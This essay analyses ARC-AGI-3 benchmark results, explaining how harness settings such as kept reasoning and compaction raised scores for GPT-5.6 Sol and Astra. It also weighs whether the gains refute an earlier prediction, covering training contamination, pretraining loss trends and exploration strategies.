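Before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is about 42 screens of 4,096 cells at one character per cell.

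OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Astra gained even more from the same kind of memory. The table gives its scores on the semi-private games at different settings for how much it reasons before acting.

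| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper. Oddly, the no-reasoning setting beat low reasoning in the Standard column, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps.

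ARC Prize says the adapter preserves and summarises the model's own work and adds no knowledge of the games. The parameters were the same in both conditions, so 62.7% isn't Astra's ceiling. The model could already do better when it was able to remember what it had worked out. The 99.9% isn't a ceiling either, because it is so close to the maximum score that the benchmark can't measure how much harder a game Astra could handle.

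ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation responded to OpenAI's results by saying that a standardised setup without provider-specific settings ensures fair comparisons. It now reports both Standard and adapter results. Comparing one model's adapter score with another's Standard score, as many news reports did with Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, mixes the effect of the model with that of the harness.

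A harness can also contain knowledge of the games, in which case a higher score is weaker evidence of the model's own ability. ARC Prize asked researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested the harnesses on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0.0% on another. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own software. The same caution applies here, and the company is making a claim about its own product. If the score is from the public games, it is also weaker evidence than an official score, because anyone can study those games.

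### Does this refute the prediction?

The "barely improve" prediction was wrong for ARC-AGI-3. With the same minimal harness, the best score rose more than a hundredfold in six months. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Astra could also work out a game's rules as it played and record them in its notes in a shorthand it invented, although the author had argued that a model can't think deeply about a new domain without changing its parameters.

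But the prediction was about games at least as complex as chess. People finish an ARC-AGI-3 game in minutes, and ARC Prize stresses that the games are deterministic and closed-ended. They are difficult largely because players have to work out the rules, whereas the rules of chess are easy to learn but choosing good moves takes years of practice. A direct test would give a model the rules of an invented game as deep as chess and measure how well it learned to play. OpenAI points to Sol's success in a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. That game is more complex than those in ARC-AGI-3, but it is a sequel, so much of it may have been familiar.

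The models weren't purely self-supervised either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the product of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The author had dismissed reinforcement learning from human feedback, arguing that it comes too late to repair what pretraining has done, so there is some reason to count Astra against the prediction. However, the author also praised AlphaGo Zero for having a reliable way to judge its moves, and a program that checks answers provides this too. If reinforcement learning of this kind produced the gains, the author may have been right about next-token prediction but wrong about what developers could build on it. In March 2026 ARC Prize still found that base models did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1 without reasoning at test time. Testing one base model on the games before and after reinforcement learning would help to settle this.

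Training on similar games could also explain part of the rise. ARC Prize believes this happened with the earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check, millions of times. The private ARC-AGI-3 games differ from the public ones to make this harder, but training on thousands of invented lookalikes might still help. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic did this.

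The author also expected useful skills to level off while loss kept falling. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, argues that loss on held-out text remains the best guide to a model's underlying ability. On a test set of OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

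Loss and game scores therefore improved quickly in the same year, the opposite of what the author expected. The two improvements could still have separate causes. Models also became much better at mathematics and programming during the years when loss was falling slowly, probably in large part because of reinforcement learning. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, Pachocki acknowledges in his post that written reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their loss.

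### Exploring without a bonus

ARC Prize's paper says that a player must choose what to aim for based partly on "its own intrinsic drive". The models did well without any reward for novelty while they played. In the Standard harness, they are told only that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win. After each action they see the new screen and the current level, and no reward updates their parameters. A model trying to win an unfamiliar game has to find out what the controls do, so exploring can be a means of winning.

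Earlier entries explored more mechanically. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning program, StochasticGoose, used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen. This is close to a curiosity reward, because it favours actions that have an effect. StochasticGoose scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had seen and scored 6.71%. Both programs tried as many actions as possible, hoping to find a solution by chance, which the rules allowed. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that a program could take up to 96,000 steps per game. The current scoring penalises such searches heavily.

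Astra's training may have included a novelty bonus of the kind tested in mathematics, so its results don't show that curiosity rewards are useless. The games also require less blind exploration than Montezuma's Revenge. Each one starts with an easy level that teaches the basics, and in one public game, ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts. A player who has understood the first level has some idea what to look for in the next.
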